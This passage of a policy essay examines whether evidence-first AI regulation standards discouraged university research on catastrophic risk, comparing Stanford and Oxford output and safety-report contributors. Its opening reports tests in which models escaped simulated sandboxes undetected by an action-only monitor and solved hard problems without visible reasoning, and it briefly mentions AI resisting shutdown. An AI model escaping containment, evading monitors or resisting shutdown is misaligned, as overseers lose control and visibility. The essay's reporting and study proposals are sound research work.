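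The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

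These results come from a deliberately difficult test. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so if it refused as often in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The researchers used a version released to them early, with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The institute has no figures on how often models evade monitors in real use.

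In the licensing example, if monitoring becomes harder, a timely warning becomes less likely, which strengthens the case for acting early even if the probability of catastrophe stays the same. The difficulty of monitoring could also be a better trigger for an if-then commitment. Developers could regularly stage escapes and other forbidden actions and measure the share their monitors catch. If that share fell below an agreed level, they would have to restrict their agents' access until it recovered. This trigger doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction, and it would go off while people could still see most of what the agents were doing.

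## Whether these standards kept universities from catastrophic-risk work

Someone with no product to sell should design those staged escapes and set the pass mark, and universities employ many of the people who could. Academics' choice of subject may depend partly on what their colleagues count as evidence. Casper and colleagues were writing about governments when they warned that requiring too high a standard of evidence for regulation can lead to "systematic neglect of certain risks". If the same standard also discouraged academics from studying these subjects, legislators would be waiting for evidence that few academics were collecting.

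### The causal claim

The claim is that universities would have done more work on catastrophic risk from frontier models between 2023 and 2026 if the Stanford and Princeton researchers had never promoted the marginal-risk test or asked for strong evidence before binding laws. The amount of work a university did can't settle this on its own, because a university that did little might have done just as little without the standards, and one that did a lot might have done more.

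The standards came too late for some versions of the claim to be true. The policy brief that introduced the marginal-risk test came out in December 2023, and the call for a "high evidentiary standard" followed in September 2024, so neither can explain why a research centre ignored catastrophic risk in 2022.

To have kept universities from this work, the standards must also have affected researchers in some way. The 17 scholars were addressing lawmakers, and they wanted more research on extreme risks. A doctoral student can study loss of control without a legislature's permission, but needs a supervisor, a grant and a journal. If supervisors, funders and journals applied the test meant for laws and rejected projects that couldn't show marginal risk, the standards would have kept people out of the field without anyone intending it.

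The standards could plausibly have limited university research indirectly too. Academics can't study incidents that companies keep secret, so if an argument weakens disclosure laws, universities have less to study. But the standards deserve little blame for the loss of SB 53's independent audits, because legislators dropped the audits against the academic experts' advice.

### What Stanford's institute published

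Stanford HAI's *Policy* describes the institute's aim as ensuring that AI is designed "to augment human capabilities and benefit society". Because this aim is so broad, work on catastrophic risk has to compete with work on hospitals, privacy and jobs.

The titles of Stanford HAI's publications give a rough idea of how catastrophic-risk work fares there. Its *Policy Publications* page lists nine items from the first half of 2024. For 2026, *Regulation, Policy, Governance*, the fuller listing *All Work Published on Regulation, Policy, Governance* and the institute's policy page together feature six research papers, briefs and official responses. For comparison, eight recent publications from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford, include Oxford Martin School's *Agentic inequality*.

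The count below leaves out events, news items and press mentions. A title counts if it clearly concerns the testing, control or governance of the most capable models, or harm on the scale of a war.

| Publications | Titles | Clearly count | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, January to June 2024 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Oxford initiative, recent | 8 | 3 | 2 |

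The three from Stanford in 2024 are a brief on how fine-tuning can make a model unsafe, the response to the US government's questions about open weights, and a brief on whether language models might escalate military and diplomatic crises. The borderline case is an assessment of how openly the government was carrying out President Biden's executive order. The rest cover subjects such as psychotherapy, privacy and legal liability in healthcare.

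The three Oxford papers that count as catastrophic-risk work cover test environments for frontier risks, the auditing and control of models, and a plan for several countries to develop advanced AI together. A paper on the future of the international AI summits and one on the economic risks of artificial general intelligence are borderline.

Stanford's share is 27% (4 of 15) and Oxford's is 38% (3 of 8), or 33% and 63% with the borderline titles. The samples are too small to establish a difference between the two centres, or a change at Stanford after 2024. The centres also chose which publications to display, so these may not be typical. Titles are a crude guide to content, since none of the 23 contains the word "catastrophic" or "existential".

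Some of the researchers who called for strong evidence before highly committal laws were also advising the government on dangerous models. On 9 September 2024, Bommasani, Liang, Ho and two colleagues responded to the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models, according to Stanford HAI. Bommasani, Liang and Ho joined the call for strong evidence fifteen days later.

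Two years later, people at HAI were sending different public messages about AI risk. On 16 September 2026 the San Francisco Examiner reported that HAI's director, James Landay, had called for more transparency and "less doomerism". Six days later, in HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, three Stanford experts discussed AI that improves itself and whether a kill switch would make it safer. They included Diyi Yang, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the political scientist Rob Reich, an associate director of HAI. On 25 September Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor, published recommendations to California's technology department on carrying out the state's transparency law for frontier models.

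Reich then joined Governor Newsom's AI advisory group, which will help guide the state's new safety framework (Pinney, 2026, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*). HAI and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, had also organised a conference for new AI regulators. The first day focused mainly on catastrophic risks.

HAI gave frontier risk a modest place among many other topics. Its director's public comments suggest that he would not have made it the top priority, regardless of the standard of evidence his colleagues preferred.

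### Existential risk on the same campus

Stanford also has a programme devoted to catastrophes, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which faculty and students launched on 15 May 2020, more than three years before the marginal-risk brief. Its co-directors are Steve Luby, a professor of medicine who specialises in infectious diseases, and Paul Edwards, who directs Stanford's programme on science, technology and society. According to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, the two teach a class on "preventing human extinction", and the initiative runs a summer research programme for undergraduates.

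The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative continued after the calls for evidence. Its *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* comes from a series of yearly meetings from 2023 to 2026, the latest on emerging technologies and existential risk. However, much of the initiative's work has little to do with AI. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* lists nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and the extreme effects of climate change among the threats the initiative studies.

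At Stanford, evidence-first scholars and existential-risk scholars appear on the same staff list. The university has its own Center for AI Safety, separate from the San Francisco non-profit that organised the extinction statement. The Stanford center's *Our People* page lists Luby and Edwards, along with Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist who co-wrote the September 2024 call for strong evidence. A shared affiliation doesn't prove that they work together, but it would be unlikely if existential risk had become a disreputable subject on campus.

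### Oxford chose its subject earlier

Oxford hosted work on frontier risk well before anyone in this dispute wrote about marginal risk. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor there, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. According to GovAI, its first research agenda, from the same year, helped to shape the field of AI governance. The centre later left the university.

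The newer Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative aims to "anticipate and mitigate lasting risks from AI". Its leaders are Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations and the regulation of frontier AI, and Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning. According to its *Technical AI Governance*, the initiative also funds doctoral students in computer science and engineering who work on technical methods of governing AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* calls the initiative a training hub for careers in government and industry, and reports that people affiliated with it hold senior posts at the EU AI Office.

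HAI funds policy research too, but its 2026 call for proposals invited technical or social science projects on regulation and governance in general. A student who wants to study how to verify limits on frontier models can apply to a programme built for that purpose at Oxford, but at Stanford would compete with someone studying medical devices. This difference probably affects what people study more than a policy article does, and much of it results from choices the two universities made years earlier.

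### Who worked on the international safety reports

The contributor lists of the international safety report allow a comparison of more universities. Bengio has chaired three editions: the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the 2026 edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. All three cover biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The call for a high standard of evidence came between the first and second editions.

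The next table counts writers and senior advisers by the university listed beside their names. It leaves out reviewers, the secretariat and the panel that governments nominated.

| University | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Princeton | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Berkeley | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| MIT | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Oxford | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cambridge | 0 | 0 | 1 |

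In every edition Stanford supplied at least as many people as any of the other five universities. Cambridge, home to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, supplied one person in three editions, so the table doesn't measure how much catastrophic-risk work a university does. Organisers who want a credible consensus have good reason to invite sceptics, and an adviser may do no more than comment on a draft.

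The 2026 edition is the best test because it dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, so anyone who had joined only for those subjects had less reason to stay. Stanford and Princeton together went from seven people to five, and Berkeley and MIT from eight to four. If evidence-first scholars were avoiding frontier risk, Stanford and Princeton should have lost a larger share of their people than Berkeley and MIT, not a smaller one.

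According to the same lists, seven of the 17 scholars who signed the September 2024 statement by Bommasani and colleagues had already contributed to the interim report that May: Bommasani, Yejin Choi, Liang, Narayanan, Alondra Nelson, Song and Gaël Varoquaux. All seven contributed again in 2025. Only Bommasani, Narayanan, Nelson and Varoquaux remained in 2026, but the group of senior advisers also shrank from 32 to 24, so the drop may not indicate a retreat.

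Bommasani and Casper, who take opposite sides on how much evidence a law needs, were in the writing group for all three editions. Kapoor joined them for the last two, including the one devoted to frontier risks.

The overlap extends to policy work, since eight of the 2025 *Science* article's 20 authors led, wrote or advised on the California report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. Of the eight, Ho, Liang and Song were senior advisers, and the others led or wrote the report.

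Scott Singer, one of the eight, also connects the *Science* article to Oxford. He listed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as one of three affiliations, after the Carnegie Endowment, so he was not simply Oxford's representative. In November 2026 Singer, Cuéllar and 11 others, including Marta Ziosi, published *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on how California should carry out SB 53. Ziosi also led the writing of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) for the Oxford initiative, with 28 co-authors including Casper and Trager. Ziosi therefore wrote with both Singer and Casper in 2026, a year after they were on opposite sides of the evidence dispute.

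### Dawn Song's signature

Song may be the clearest example of someone in both camps. She signed the extinction statement and co-wrote both the *Science* paper on extreme risks and the call for strong evidence. Then, in July 2026, she signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

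The statement describes its 1,171 signatories as employees of frontier AI companies and lists Song as "VP, AI Research, Meta", not as a Berkeley professor. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) had reported that Meta was hiring her, Koyejo and Bo Li, the founders of an AI security company. Her signature is therefore not evidence that Berkeley, or academics in general, had taken up the frontier-risk agenda. It doesn't commit Meta either, since the signatories' comments express personal views.

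In her comment, Song cites CyberGym and ExploitGym, two evaluations of AI hacking ability, as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Defenders of the evidence-first approach could present this as an example of their method, in which a researcher measures a danger and then asks the government to prepare. But Song had signed a warning about extinction three years earlier, so the measurements can't have been what first convinced her that the risk was serious.

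The request also does not conflict with what she signed in 2024. It is for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown now, so the 2024 standard would require less evidence for it than for a halt.

Song kept her academic role when she joined Meta. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists her as a steering committee member from Berkeley and Casper as one of three lead writers. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* also lists Song as a Berkeley professor, with a 2025 senior fellowship for work on "assurance".

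### Blocked, redirected or already decided

The evidence fits three accounts of what the standards did, though not equally well.

There is no obvious sign that the standards blocked catastrophic-risk work. The scholars who promoted them did not clearly avoid it, and it did not clearly decline around them after 2024. The existential-risk initiative kept meeting, HAI kept commenting on frontier rules, and most of the people who moved between the camps continued to do so. This is only weak evidence about subjects that are hard to measure and about young researchers, who depend on other people's approval far more than Liang or Song does. A theoretical paper on why a future system might resist shutdown would have more trouble passing a marginal-risk test than a study of hacking, so if the standards did block anything, it was probably theoretical work of that kind.

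The second account is that the standards redirected academics towards measurement and transparency. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford HAI brief co-written by Koyejo, is an example of such work. It recommends that officials ask what a company claims about its model, what it tested, and whether the tests match the claims.

Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about other sciences or open-ended questions, and they think it largely fails to show general reasoning. To show that, a developer would have to test other kinds of reasoning and show that the results agree with established measures, such as real graduate exams.

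Tests for dangerous abilities have the same problem, as the gap between models' virology scores and novices' laboratory results showed. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a poor test can make an unsafe system look safe or lead officials to restrict a safe one. Such work is useful to people who fear a catastrophe, although the brief is mostly about inflated claims of ability.

It is hard to call this redirection, because people can only be redirected from something they were doing or would have done. Stanford's foundation-model centre specialised in building and evaluating models, so its members would naturally have been interested in measurement even without a new policy standard. Oxford's initiative had no such standard to follow, yet it also publishes work on test environments and auditing. The whole field seems to have moved towards measurement as the models improved.

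On the third account, the standards expressed preferences that people already had. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed during the fight over SB 1047 that many of those calling for evidence-based policy were notably sceptical of catastrophic risk. A headline in Stanford HAI's *Real AI Threats Are Disinformation, Bias, And Lack Of Transparency* attributes that view to Landay. Someone who holds it has little reason to fund work on extinction risk and would find a demand for strong evidence attractive. The preference would then explain both the standard and the choice of subject, and neither would have caused the other.

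This explains the differences between centres better than it explains individuals, since Oxford, HAI and the existential-risk initiative had each chosen a purpose by 2020 or built on the work of colleagues who had. Song plainly wasn't dismissing the danger when she asked for strong evidence, and Bommasani spent much of the period writing about it.

Money and careers could explain much of what remains. By June 2022 the existential-risk initiative had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which gives priority to such risks, so its existence may be better evidence of donors' priorities than of academic standards. Researchers without permanent jobs need results they can publish, and benchmarks produce those more reliably than arguments about systems nobody has built. Companies also compete for academic researchers, as Meta did for Song and Koyejo. Casper and colleagues stress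 ties to industry, which could discourage work that might lead to costly regulation, but Song signed despite having such ties.

### How to measure the effect

Neither Casper and colleagues nor the scholars they criticise tried to measure how the standards affected university research. A first study could compare universities where someone signed the 2024 statement with similar ones where nobody did. Raters who didn't know each paper's university or date would read the abstracts of AI papers from 2018 to 2027 and mark those on catastrophic risk.

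Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of such papers rose from 4% to 7% at the signatories' universities and from 4% to 10% elsewhere. The estimated effect of the standards would be

(7 − 4) − (10 − 4) = −3 percentage points

Catastrophic-risk work grew at the signatories' universities, but by less than it might have. A count like the one of HAI's titles could not detect this shortfall, even with thousands of publications, because it has nothing to compare the growth with.

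The estimate is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have grown similarly. Researchers could check whether the groups did so before 2024, and would have to account for grants that arrived at the same time. Anyone can read the statement online, so it could also have discouraged people everywhere, in which case the comparison would underestimate its effect.

A funder could test whether the marginal-risk test makes reviewers less likely to recommend proposals on catastrophic risk. It would randomly assign half the reviewers to apply the test and the rest to use the normal criteria. If reviewers usually recommend 40% of these proposals, about 350 reviews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. The funder would also need to include proposals on privacy or bias, in case the test lowers recommendation rates for every topic. Detecting whether the rate falls 10 percentage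 points more for catastrophic-risk proposals than for the others would take about four times as many reviews in total.

This would show what effect the test has when reviewers apply it, but not how often they apply it. To learn that, researchers would need the written comments on real applications, especially the rejected ones. Funders could share these comments in confidence, and an easy first step would be to search those written before and after December 2023 for phrases such as "no evidence of marginal risk".
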